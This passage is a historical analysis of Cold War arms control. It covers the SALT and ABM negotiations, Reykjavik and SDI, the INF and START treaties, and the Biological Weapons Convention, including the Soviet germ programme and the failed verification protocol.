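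The negotiators also failed to define a "heavy" missile. The Interim Agreement prohibited both sides from converting light-missile silos into heavy-missile silos, and they agreed not to enlarge a silo's dimensions by more than 10 to 15%. But the Soviets, who already had bigger replacements in development, would not accept a definition of "heavy". On the day of the signing, the American delegation announced its own definition, under which a missile was heavy if its volume was significantly greater than that of the largest light missile then in service.

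In such a unilateral statement, one party tells the other how it will read an agreement, but the other is not bound to read it that way. The Soviet Union later put the SS-19, a much larger missile with six warheads, into rebuilt silos that had held the SS-11. Critics in Washington called this cheating, based on a definition that Moscow had openly declined to accept.

The two sides also disagreed about whether to count American aircraft in Europe and on carriers, many of which could reach the Soviet Union with nuclear bombs. The Soviets wanted to count any weapon that could hit their territory, while the Americans counted only weapons of intercontinental range and said the aircraft were there to defend their allies. Lebedev recalled that the Soviets decided to leave the matter for the next round of talks. The American notes of May 1972 described these aircraft, together with allied forces,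 as the only thing the United States had left to bargain with.

The Americans made another unilateral statement, about the ABM Treaty, saying that the United States might have grounds to withdraw if the two sides did not reach a more complete agreement on offensive weapons within five years. They did not reach one in that time, but the United States stayed in the treaty. These statements allowed the delegations to finish on time and helped officials defend the agreements at home. They did not settle the disputes, which came back within a few years as accusations of bad faith.

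### Why Moscow agreed

Adler argues that American scientists and strategists developed a theory of arms control in which defences were destabilising, and persuaded their own government to negotiate on that basis. In Adler's account, the theory then spread to the Soviet Union and became the foundation of the treaty. The two sides certainly had plenty of contact. Timerbaev mentions that American officials had used the Pugwash conferences of scientists to pass on their early proposals. At a 1967 meeting between American and Soviet specialists, the Soviets proposed an agenda that included ways of reducing missile defences and "keeping them thin", according to papers at the National Security Archive.

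Soviet officials who knew the American theory were not necessarily persuaded by it, however. Kosygin stated it in London and still found it astounding. Novikov accepted something close to it, but he also thought that a national defence would not work and would waste billions of roubles. Those reasons would have been enough for him to oppose one without any theory of stability.

Of the possible explanations, cost has the most direct support from Soviet statements. During the second lunch at Glassboro, Kosygin told Johnson that he had to go home and present a three-year budget that could not satisfy everyone who wanted money. Time's *The ABM* reported that Soviet military spending roughly equalled American military spending outside Vietnam, from an economy about half the size. The Soviets also had reason to fear losing an expensive race. An American briefing to NATO, *NAC ABM Briefing MAR 1967*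 (1967), described Galosh as a rough counterpart of the American Spartan interceptor, "though less advanced".

But missile defence was also expensive in 1967, when Kosygin refused to discuss it on its own. By 1970 the Americans had begun building Safeguard, so a treaty would now stop an American programme as well as a Soviet one. The Soviet Union had also caught up in missiles. Georgy Arbatov, a leading Soviet expert on the United States, said this parity would make it easier for the two countries to act on their wish to limit the arms race.

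The historian John Maurer argues in *Competitive Arms Control* (2022) that Nixon and his advisers saw SALT as another way to compete. They wanted to cap the missiles the Soviet Union was building quickly while keeping the United States free to use its better technology. The notes of May 1972 fit this account well, although the available copy comes from a private website and should be treated with some caution. According to the notes, officials should stress that the agreements affected no offensive programme the United States had under way, whereas the Soviets were "in full production". The United States could not compete in missile numbers until 1978, and Congress might not pay for a race in missile defence.

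The same notes contain the complaint that the offensive agreement ratified Soviet superiority, because the Soviets could catch up in MIRVs while the Americans could not catch up in missiles. An American official could therefore think the deal favoured either side, depending on how much weight he gave to numbers or technology. Such disagreement can help a negotiation, because optimism about how an agreement will turn out, unlike optimism about winning a race, widens the bargaining range. Maurer's explanation is more convincing for Washington than for Moscow, because there is much less evidence about Soviet motives. It also needs an independent measure of advantage, because almost any bargain looks competitive if the only test is whether the parties were satisfied with it.

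After 1972 the Soviet Union modernised the Moscow defence, maintained a very large air defence and civil defence effort, and built accurate missiles that could destroy silos. Leaders who had adopted the theory behind the treaty should have lost interest in protecting themselves and in threatening American missiles, so this is rough evidence that Soviet leaders had not adopted it. Cost and competition both explain this behaviour better than Adler's account does. Adler may still be right about the scientists and diplomats, who gave Soviet leaders a respectable argument for a limit they had other reasons to want.

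### Whether Soviet planners accepted vulnerability

American officials often assumed that by signing the treaty the Soviet Union had accepted mutual vulnerability. Accepting it could mean believing that neither side could escape destruction in a nuclear war, or believing that both sides were better off because neither could.

After the Cold War, John Hines, Ellis Mishulovich and John Shull interviewed former Soviet officers, officials and weapons designers for *Soviet Intentions 1965–1985* (1995), a study commissioned by the Pentagon. The interviews strongly support the first belief but give little support to the second. General Andrian Danilevich, a senior planner on the General Staff, described an exercise in 1972, the year of the treaty. Officers briefed the leadership on the likely results of an American first strike, including 80 million Soviet dead. They then asked Leonid Brezhnev,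 the party leader, to press a button that would launch three missiles with dummy warheads. Brezhnev was pale and trembling, and kept asking his defence minister whether it was really only an exercise. His planners nonetheless kept looking for ways to fight a nuclear war and emerge better off than the enemy.

The men interviewed spoke twenty years after the events, and some had reputations to protect. Raymond Garthoff, who served on the American delegation, had read Soviet writings of the time as evidence that Moscow accepted mutual deterrence. A general can dread nuclear war and still want an advantage in one, so Garthoff's evidence and the interviews conflict less than they first seem to.

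Brendan Green and Austin Long argue in *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017) that Soviet leaders did not even regard mutual vulnerability as secure, because they feared that improving American weapons might eventually destroy their ability to retaliate. On that view, a limit on American defences appealed to Moscow because it helped Soviet missiles get through, whether or not anyone thought it was good to leave Soviet cities exposed. Most of their evidence comes from the later Cold War, so it helps explain why Moscow kept to the treaty more than why it signed.

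The treaty did not depend on the answer. It required the Soviet Union to leave its territory undefended, and the Soviet Union largely did so while the treaty lasted. The misunderstanding did more damage in American politics. Officials who had told the public that Moscow now shared their view of stability struggled to explain the Soviet silo-destroying missiles of the mid-1970s, and critics treated those missiles as proof that arms control itself had failed.

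### The price of leaving out multiple warheads

In a June 1972 briefing quoted by the National Security Archive, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told members of Congress that limits on defence would reduce the incentive to keep deploying offensive systems. The number of launchers did level off, but between 1970 and 1980 the number of American strategic warheads roughly doubled and the Soviet number roughly tripled, mostly because of MIRVs. Missile defences had been one of the main justifications for MIRVs, since several warheads are harder to intercept than one, but the programmes continued after the treaty removed that justification.

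MIRVs also weakened crisis stability. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, an attacker that fires everything destroys 500 silos and has nothing left, while its victim still has 500 missiles. If each carries three, the attacker can destroy all 1,000 silos with 667 missiles and keep 333 in reserve. The victim could still have retaliated with submarines and bombers, so the attacker's advantage was smaller than this arithmetic implies. But fear of such an attack dominated American debate about nuclear weapons in the late 1970s.

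The United States had refused to give up its lead in MIRVs, but it then felt more threatened by them than the Soviet Union did. Soviet missiles were larger, so they could carry more warheads each once Soviet engineers had mastered the technology. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with MIRVs more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

The harm done by omitting MIRVs depends on what else the two sides could have agreed to. By 1972 American MIRVs were already in service. A ban would have required the Soviets to accept inspections or the Americans to make a sacrifice, and neither side was willing, so insisting on a ban would probably have meant no treaty. The better opportunity came earlier, before the Americans had finished their tests. Radars and ships could observe flight tests from outside a country, so a test ban would not have needed inspectors.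 In April 1970 the US Senate voted 72 to 6 for a mutual halt. But a test ban was easiest to verify while only one side had MIRVs to test, and that side had the least reason to agree.

### The American withdrawal

The treaty survived the 1980s, when the two governments argued over whether it allowed tests of space-based defences, and it outlasted the Soviet Union. By the late 1990s, many American officials were more worried about a few missiles from North Korea or Iran than about Russia's thousands. Assured destruction did little to reassure anyone who doubted that such governments could be deterred.

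On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the six months' notice that the ABM Treaty required for withdrawal, arguing that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against terrorists and hostile states. Russian President Vladimir Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The United States left the treaty on 13 June 2002. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a treaty signed in 1993 that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never taken effect.

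## Missile defence in the 1980s: Reykjavik, the INF Treaty and START I

In 1967 Kosygin thought it immoral to leave people undefended, and the Americans urged him to give up missile defence. By 1986 the two governments had swapped positions. At that year's summit in Reykjavik, Iceland, President Ronald Reagan asked the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, what the hell the ABM Treaty was defending, since it left each country with only a threat to retaliate. Gorbachev answered that responsible leaders had signed it after years of discussion because they recognised that an effective defence was impossible and that attempting one would fuel the arms race. His argument was similar to McNamara's at Glassboro. The exchange appears in the American record of the summit, published by the National Security Archive.

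Reagan and Gorbachev left Reykjavik without an agreement because Gorbachev had made everything else conditional on limits to missile defence. Within five years their governments had signed two treaties on offensive weapons, although they still disagreed about missile defence.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In a televised speech on 23 March 1983, Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on ways to destroy ballistic missiles in flight. Critics called it Star Wars because some of the proposed weapons would be in space. In *Announcement of Strategic Defense Initiative*, Reagan (1983) granted that the threat of retaliation had prevented nuclear war for more than three decades, but asked whether it wouldn't be better "to save lives than to avenge them".

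By Reykjavik, Reagan was also arguing that if the United States and the Soviet Union scrapped their ballistic missiles and built defences, neither would need to fear a disarming first strike. Ballistic missiles arrive within minutes and nobody can recall them, whereas bombers and cruise missiles are too slow for a surprise attack. He said the defences would also protect against cheating or a "madman" in a third country, and compared them to the gas masks that people kept after governments outlawed poison gas.

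Reagan had admitted in 1983 that defences paired with offensive weapons could look aggressive. Within days Yuri Andropov, then the Soviet leader, made that accusation, calling SDI "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union" (quoted in Time's *Reagan for the Defense*). Hartman (1983), the American ambassador in Moscow, reported in *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* that Andropov argued the United States wanted to be able to strike first and then stop whatever the Soviet Union fired back. Hartman also noted that Andropov, unlike the Soviet news agency, did not claim the programme would break the ABM Treaty.

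Large cuts in offensive weapons would make this fear more reasonable at first. In the earlier invented example, A had 600 warheads, 250 would survive a surprise attack, and B's interceptors could stop 100 of those. If A cuts its arsenal to 300 and the same proportion survives, it has 125 left, and only 25 get past the interceptors. But if both sides cut to zero, the interceptors threaten nobody, and they would stop an attack by a side that had cheated and hidden a few dozen missiles. Reagan talked mostly about the world after the cuts and Gorbachev mostly about the years during them, so both could have been right.

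### Rereading the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty banned the development and testing of space-based defences, which seemed to confine much of SDI to research. On 6 October 1985 Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, announced on television that the treaty permitted the development and testing of systems based on "new physical concepts" (Harbour, *The ABM Treaty, New Technology and the Strategic Defense Initiative*). Such a system might use a laser instead of an interceptor missile. In a statement attached to the treaty, the two sides had promised to discuss limits on systems using "other physical principles" if anyone created them. McFarlane argued that the ban on testing didn't apply to these systems.

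The next day Paul Nitze, who had helped to negotiate the treaty, wrote to McFarlane, pointing out in *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State* that officials had until then told Congress and the allies that the ban covered such systems too. McFarlane (1985), in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs*, told Reagan that the new reading "came to light" while officials were looking for the boundaries of SDI research, which is a poor way to reach a neutral reading of a treaty.

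Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, found the ABM Treaty ambiguous. He described three possible readings, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Congress Gets Legal Study of ABM Treaty*. The narrow reading banned every system that was not fixed and land-based. The broad reading, which he favoured, allowed testing but not deployment of systems using new physical principles. An even broader reading allowed deployment as well.

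Reagan decided that the broad reading of the ABM Treaty was "fully justified" but kept SDI within the narrow one for the time being, according to a White House paper held by the Reagan Library (2025). This met some of the allies' objections, but the United States now claimed a right to carry out tests it had previously called illegal. Gorbachev could therefore no longer tell from an American promise to obey the treaty which tests to expect.

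### What each side offered at Reykjavik

Gorbachev had asked for the Reykjavik meeting, which took place on 11 and 12 October 1986. Briefing papers published by the National Security Archive (2006) show that American officials expected little more than preparation for a later summit and hoped, at best, to agree on a limit for missile warheads between the American figure of 5,500 and the Soviet figure of 6,400. Gorbachev instead proposed halving all strategic weapons and removing intermediate-range missiles from Europe, without counting the British and French forces that Moscow had long wanted to include.

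By lunchtime on the second day, the two leaders had agreed on the halving and on most of the terms for intermediate-range missiles. Neither side would keep any in Europe, but the Soviets could have 100 warheads in Asia and the Americans 100 on their own territory. Gorbachev then insisted that these measures formed a package with missile defence and a test ban. Reagan did not want them linked. According to the Office of the Historian, he asked whether they were really going to leave with nothing, and Gorbachev said they were. They agreed to try once more that afternoon.

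The table summarises the four proposals on missile defence. Their texts are in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Delegation* (1986).

| Proposal | Testing of defences | Offensive weapons | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet, 11 October | Space-based parts only in laboratories, for ten years | Separate proposal to halve strategic weapons | Negotiate |
| First American, 12 October | Whatever the ABM Treaty permits, for five years and then five more if cuts stay on schedule | Halve strategic weapons by 1991, then eliminate ballistic missiles | Either side may deploy defences |
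| Soviet reply, 12 October | Space-based parts only in laboratories, for ten years | Halve strategic weapons by 1991, eliminate them by 1996 | Negotiate (Gorbachev added this orally) |
| Final American, 12 October | Whatever the ABM Treaty permits, for ten years | Halve strategic weapons by 1991, eliminate ballistic missiles by 1996 | Either side may deploy defences unless they agree otherwise |

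The drafts also differed over which offensive weapons to eliminate. The Americans proposed to abolish ballistic missiles, which Reagan considered the destabilising weapons, but the United States would have kept its bombers. Gorbachev wanted to abolish bombers too. The leaders resolved this difference in a few minutes by going further than either draft. Reagan said it would be fine with him to eliminate all nuclear weapons, Gorbachev said "We can do that", and the secretary of state, George Shultz, said "Let's do it."

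Washington probably would not have carried this out. After the summit, Reagan's staff left the abolition of all nuclear weapons out of the official follow-up plan. The Joint Chiefs warned that even eliminating ballistic missiles would require large increases in conventional military spending.

### The word "laboratory"

That left the question of where the Americans could test. Gorbachev asked whether they had deliberately left laboratories out of their final text, and Reagan said they had. Gorbachev feared that without a mention of laboratories, one side could test wherever it liked "while claiming that it is not violating the ABM Treaty", according to the Soviet record in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986). He described the risk fairly, given the previous year's reinterpretation of the treaty.

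Gorbachev said that he wasn't asking Reagan to abandon SDI, and that laboratory work could include mock-ups and prototypes. Reagan replied that researchers eventually have to test what they have built outdoors. He had also promised the American people not to give up SDI, and his conservative critics were already "kicking his brains out". Gorbachev said that he would sign in two minutes if Reagan would ban tests in space, but that Moscow would call him a fool if he let the Americans test there while he was destroying Soviet missiles.

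Reagan complained that they were about to lose a historic agreement over one word, and asked Gorbachev to give way as a personal favour. Gorbachev answered that he could have understood a request to buy more American grain, but that this was a matter of principle. The American and Soviet records agree closely, though only the Soviet one has Reagan saying at the end that he thought Gorbachev had never wanted an agreement.

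Gorbachev refused even though he had told Reagan the day before that SDI was not at present a military concern and that the Soviet response would be "asymmetrical". His scientists had advised him that decoys and extra warheads could defeat a missile defence cheaply, but these are useful only to a country that still has missiles. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have destroyed its last ballistic missiles by 1996, just as the United States became free to deploy defences. Gorbachev feared that a decade of tests would leave the Americans ready to do so. Keeping the tests in laboratories would have given the Soviet Union more time to respond.

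Reagan's concern also looks weaker in hindsight. The United States ended SDI in 1993 without putting any weapons in orbit, so limiting the programme to laboratory research for ten years would probably have made little difference. But Reagan could not have known that in 1986, and Congress might have been reluctant to fund a programme confined to laboratories.

### The offer to share

To address the fear of a first strike, Reagan offered a treaty committing the United States to share the benefits of missile defence once both sides had eliminated ballistic missiles. Gorbachev said he could not take this seriously, since the Americans would not even sell the Soviet Union oil-drilling equipment or milk factories. He said sharing high technology would be "a second American Revolution" and would not happen. Reagan replied that he would give up the project if he thought the benefits would not go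 to others, according to the American record at the National Security Archive.

Reagan seems to have meant his offer to share missile defence. But his second term would end in January 1989, and the sharing would come years later, after the Soviet Union had given up its missiles. Gorbachev would have had to trust future presidents, as well as a military that was likely to object. This is Fearon's commitment problem, and Reagan's sincerity could not solve it. Georgy Arbatov, who was at the overnight talks between the two sides' experts, told Nitze that the American plan required "an exceptional level of trust".

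The National Security Archive asks what would have happened if Gorbachev had simply accepted the offer, which would have put the United States under pressure to deliver. He could have tested it at less risk by asking for some of the technology first, or by tying each missile cut to a transfer of technology. Neither record shows him suggesting this.

On 30 October the Soviet leadership discussed a new position that would allow tests in the air and at test sites on the ground, but still not in space. The National Security Archive describes this as largely accepting Reagan's formula. That seems generous, because tests in space were the reason Gorbachev had refused to sign. Shultz declined to discuss the limits of permitted testing when he met the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in November. The Iran-Contra scandal, over secret arms sales to Iran, was then beginning to weaken Reagan.

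### Taking the package apart

On 28 February 1987 Gorbachev announced that he would negotiate on intermediate-range missiles separately. Two weeks earlier, the physicist Andrei Sakharov had publicly called for dropping the link between missile cuts and SDI, arguing that SDI would never work against a capable opponent.

Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty that December. It banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres and did not limit missile defence. It went further than the terms at Reykjavik because Gorbachev had also given up the 100 warheads in Asia. When it came into force in June 1988, the two leaders called it the first agreement to eliminate "an entire class" of their nuclear arms (Reagan Library, 1988). The two countries destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles in three years, about 1,850 of them Soviet.

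Moscow had spent the early 1960s arguing over whether to allow three inspections a year, but at Reykjavik Gorbachev told Reagan that the Soviets would want verification three times as much as the Americans did. Under the INF Treaty, each side's inspectors visited the other's bases and watched it destroy missiles. The Americans also kept a permanent team outside a missile factory at Votkinsk, where the Soviet Union still built a permitted long-range missile with a first stage much like that of the banned SS-20. Satellite images would not have been a reliable way to tell the two apart.

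The INF Treaty benefited both sides regardless of what happened to SDI. It eliminated American Pershing II missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory in minutes, and a larger number of Soviet missiles aimed at American allies. A bargaining range for intermediate-range missiles already existed, but the two sides could not use it while the package tied those missiles to SDI.

A treaty on strategic weapons took longer because they were more directly connected to missile defence. Moscow insisted on an agreement on defences as a condition of the treaty until September 1989, when Shevardnadze told the Americans that the Soviet Union would complete the treaty without one. Gorbachev and Reagan's successor, George H. W. Bush, signed START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, on 31 July 1991. It limited each side to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and to 6,000 warheads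 under the treaty's counting rules.

The Soviets partly kept the link between START I and missile defence. In June 1991 they declared that START I would be viable only while both sides kept to the ABM Treaty, and that an American breach or withdrawal could justify the Soviets leaving START I. The United States did not accept this. The declaration mirrored the unilateral statement the United States had made in 1972 about leaving the ABM Treaty.

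### Shared words in June 1990

At a summit in Washington in June 1990, Bush and Gorbachev issued a joint statement on the talks that would follow START I. They agreed to seek measures that "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike", make weapons more likely to survive an attack, and reduce the number of warheads on each missile. The statement (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990) reads much like the theory of strategic stability that American strategists had developed around 1960.

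The two governments probably shared a view on offensive weapons by then. The statement explains why a missile with many warheads is dangerous in terms that both could apply, and the United States and Russia acted on it when they signed START II in January 1993. But the statement also suited American interests, because it singled out heavy missiles and land-based missiles with several warheads, the Soviet Union's greatest strength, and not the submarine missiles on which the United States relied more. A Soviet government under less financial pressure might have objected to the same theory.

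The two sides agreed on little about defences beyond the wording of their statement. They promised to "implement an appropriate relationship between strategic offenses and defenses", which Reagan and Gorbachev could both have signed at Reykjavik. One side could take this to mean building more defences as missiles became fewer, while the other could take it to mean keeping defences small so that missiles could become fewer. They referred the question back to the existing talks in Geneva, where negotiators had been discussing it since 1985.

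The Soviet declaration of 1991 suggests that the two sides had still not resolved their disagreement a year later. In 1999 the American and Russian presidents still called the ABM Treaty "a cornerstone of strategic stability", in a statement reprinted in govinfo's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1999). Two and a half years later, another American president gave notice of withdrawal from the treaty. The vague wording was useful to both sides because it allowed work on START I to continue despite the disagreement, but it would have been a poor basis for deciding whether a particular test was legal.

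### Linkage or a new leadership

These events seem to show that rivals can make progress by separating the questions they agree on from the one they don't. The INF Treaty is good evidence for this. Reagan and Gorbachev settled most of its terms on 12 October 1986 and signed it fourteen months later, without either changing his mind about missile defence.

The alternative explanation is that Soviet policy changed after Gorbachev came to power in 1985. He wanted to reduce military spending and improve relations with the West. He accepted foreign inspectors and agreed to destroy more than twice as many missiles as the Americans, which his predecessors would almost certainly have refused. Andropov's government had walked out of the talks on intermediate-range missiles in 1983, when the issue was not yet part of a package with SDI, so separating the issues would not have produced a treaty then.

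Gorbachev's decision to stop making arms reductions conditional on limits to SDI also depended on whether he believed that SDI was years from working and that the Soviet Union could counter it cheaply. Linkage is hardest to remove when a government thinks the disputed weapon is about to become decisive, because it then needs all the leverage it can get from withholding concessions.

The new Soviet leadership made the INF Treaty's terms possible, and the end of linkage explains why it could be signed in 1987 but not in 1986. Linkage is a weaker explanation for START I. By 1991 the Soviet Union had lost its allies in Eastern Europe and was running out of money, so it had strong reasons to sign regardless of what happened to missile defence. That October, less than three months before his government ended, Gorbachev made an announcement on strategic defence that the Heritage Foundation's *Removing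 the ABM Treaty Obstacle to U.S. and Soviet Defenses Against Missiles* described as "a startling breakthrough".

Moscow lost a concession by removing linkage. In response to the package, Reagan had offered not to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years, but Gorbachev got no such promise once he had separated the issues. The promise would have expired in 1996, however, so it would not have prevented the American withdrawal in 2002.

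### The end of the treaties

Russia did not use the 1991 declaration to leave START I when the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty. START I expired in December 2009, and the two countries replaced it with New START, which limited each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. They still disagreed about missile defence when they signed it in 2010. Russia declared that the treaty would be viable only if the United States did not build up its missile defences, and the United States declared that it would continue to improve them.

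The INF Treaty ended in August 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The treaty's inspections had stopped in 2001 on the assumption that the missiles were gone for good, so neither government had a right to visit the other's sites to settle the dispute.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would stay within the numerical limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor.

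## The Biological Weapons Convention: a limit defined by purpose

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, limits germs according to their purpose. A state may keep anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. The missile treaties of the Cold War, by contrast, limited things that satellites could see or inspectors could count. The convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which helped to write it, expanded its germ weapons programme soon after signing.

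### What Article I permits

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of biological weapons. Article I of the convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs or toxins unless a state can justify their type and quantity by "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". It also bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver them for hostile purposes.

A test of purpose covers every germ, including those that scientists have yet to discover or create, which a list of forbidden organisms would have missed. A list would have been easier to check, but it would also have obstructed medical research. The drawback of a purpose test is that the same laboratory work can comply with the treaty or break it, depending on its purpose. Suppose a laboratory's staff dry anthrax into a fine powder and spray it at vaccinated monkeys in a sealed chamber. The experiment shows how well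 the vaccine works, but also how well the powder would work as a weapon. Quantity is some guide to purpose, since nobody needs tonnes of anthrax to test a vaccine, but the treaty sets no numerical limit.

In September 2001 the New York Times revealed that the CIA had built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from commercially available parts. The bomblet contained no live agent, and the factory made only harmless bacteria. Officials called the work defensive because it showed what an enemy could do, though some government lawyers had doubted that the treaty allowed the bomblet. If the United States had found the same projects in Russia, it would probably have called them violations.

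### Why there were no inspectors

Diplomats had long negotiated over chemical and biological weapons together. Britain proposed a separate biological treaty in 1969, and the Soviet Union resisted until March 1971, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological*. The United States favoured separation because armies had used chemical weapons in modern wars and many states kept them as a deterrent. Those states would not give them up without reliable assurance that others had too.

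The United States needed less assurance of Soviet compliance on biological weapons because it had already decided to give them up. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological warfare unconditionally and confined the American programme to defence. If the Soviet Union cheated, the United States would still have nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The Soviet Union still refused to admit foreign inspectors, and British officials doubted that inspectors could reliably find a biological weapons programme.

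The negotiators settled for a right to complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it considered the controls inadequate. China, which did not join until 1984, called the convention a "sham".

### The Soviet programme

In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that appeared to be a civilian biotechnology enterprise. It worked alongside the military's own laboratories, and the whole programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, is the most detailed history of the programme.

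One Biopreparat plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could have produced about 300 tonnes of anthrax within a year of an order to mobilise. It shared its site with a civilian factory and did not need to keep a large stockpile in peacetime. The violation therefore consisted largely of a plan to use the equipment to make anthrax in a war.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The United States questioned this the following year, but Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had campaigned against germ weapons, found the Soviet explanation plausible after speaking to doctors who had treated the victims. He could not investigate in the city until 1992. In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson and his colleagues showed that most of the victims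 had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, and that livestock had died farther along the same line.

Even this did not settle whether the laboratory had broken the treaty. Meselson's team calculated that the cloud could have contained less than a gram of spores, an amount a defensive laboratory might keep, though other estimates are much higher. Better evidence of purpose came from people inside the programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it. Russia also declared to the other parties that the Soviet offensive programme had continued until March of that year. Russian officials now deny again that the programme existed, and foreign inspectors have never been allowed into the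 main military laboratories.

### Soviet suspicions of the United States

Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found them derelict or converted to other work. By his account, his superiors still wanted a report saying the United States had a programme.

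The American government may have encouraged the suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, the former SALT delegate, argued in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that the FBI had used double agents to persuade Soviet intelligence that the United States was secretly continuing its germ weapons work. Moscow could also have noticed a small real breach, since a Senate committee found in 1975 that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order to destroy such stocks.

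It is much less certain that these suspicions caused the Soviet expansion. Alibek wrote after moving to the United States, and Garthoff could not show that the false reports influenced the decision. Soviet biologists also had their own reasons to want the programme. Their field had fallen badly behind under Stalin, and one of them, Yuri Ovchinnikov, won funding for modern genetics by telling Soviet leaders that it could produce new weapons.

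But the belief would have made cheating easier to justify, and the treaty gave the Americans no good way to correct it. They knew they had closed their weapons programme and could not prove it. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to exchange visits, but these didn't resolve the doubts either. In 1994 the Russians chose to inspect a Pfizer antibiotics plant in Indiana, which the US Army had built during the Second World War to make anthrax bombs.

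### The collapse of the protocol

In 1995 the parties began negotiating a legally binding protocol to check compliance. By the spring of 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had a full draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes and certain other facilities. Inspectors would have made some routine visits to declared sites, and a state could have requested an investigation of a suspected violation.

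On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft and said that redrafting could not fix it. The United States argued that visits would not catch a determined cheat, who could hide weapons work in an undeclared building or clean up before the inspectors arrived. It also objected that the visits could expose drug companies' trade secrets and weaknesses in American biodefence. Countries also disagreed about export controls, which some developing countries hoped to loosen through the protocol.

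A hypothetical example shows why the first objection was serious. Suppose 1,000 plants have suitable equipment and five of them make weapons. Inspectors flag 60% of the plants that make weapons and 5% of those that don't. Inspecting every plant would then produce three correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so an accusation based on a visit alone would be wrong about 94% of the time.

Supporters of the protocol, including most of Washington's European allies, replied that inspectors would not rely on a single visit. A country that cheated would have to keep its declarations, purchases and staff records consistent for years, and inspectors could investigate any discrepancy. UN inspectors in Iraq had shown that this could work. They could not prove what Iraq's fermenters had been for, but they found that the country had imported tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which bacteria multiply,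 that its hospitals did not need. In July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological weapons. However, the inspectors had needed four years, even with powers that a victorious coalition had imposed after a war.

On trade secrets, supporters of the protocol pointed to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Inspectors were already visiting chemical plants under that treaty, and its rules let companies shield sensitive equipment. Supporters also complained that American negotiators had spent years weakening the protocol's inspections and then rejected the protocol as too weak.

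The objection that visits would miss a determined cheat was harder to answer, because nobody had tried such visits on a state that was hiding a programme and had not lost a war.

The Americans offered no binding alternative. On the last day of the treaty's review conference that December, they proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

### Missile silos and fermenters

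Daley attributes the protocol's failure partly to ordinary politics and partly to the technology. A fermenter, the heated tank in which a factory grows microbes, can produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent.

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe give a general account of why this matters, based on how easily an outsider can distinguish a technology's military uses from its civilian ones and how deeply the technology is integrated into the armed forces and the economy. When the uses are hard to tell apart, a treaty needs closer inspection. Deep integration makes inspection riskier for the inspected country, because an inspector who comes to check one thing can learn about many others. Where both problems occur, in what they call the "dead zone", governments reject most possible agreements.

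The first problem went away for long-range missiles during the 1960s. Early Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities, so when the United States proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it wanted to inspect both, and Moscow refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos while space rockets still stood on open pads, and the Americans stopped asking for inspections. Vaynman and Volpe attribute that decision more to this difference than to better satellites. The table applies their tests to silos and fermenters.

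| | Missile silo, 1970s | Fermenter |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | Unlike a space launch pad | The same for a vaccine or a weapon |
| Production | Separate from civilian rockets | Shared until late steps, such as milling the powder |
| Location | Isolated missile fields | Ordinary factories and laboratories |
| Time to convert from civilian use | Long | Possibly days |
| What else an inspector learns | Little outside the missile force | Commercial strains and methods |

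Their evidence covers 29 episodes in the history of 24 weapon technologies. Five fall in the dead zone: biological weapons, cyber weapons, recent drones, space technology since 1970 and motor vehicles. Only biological weapons produced an agreement, and it had no verification. Motor vehicles are weak support for the theory, since there is little sign that governments ever wanted to limit them.

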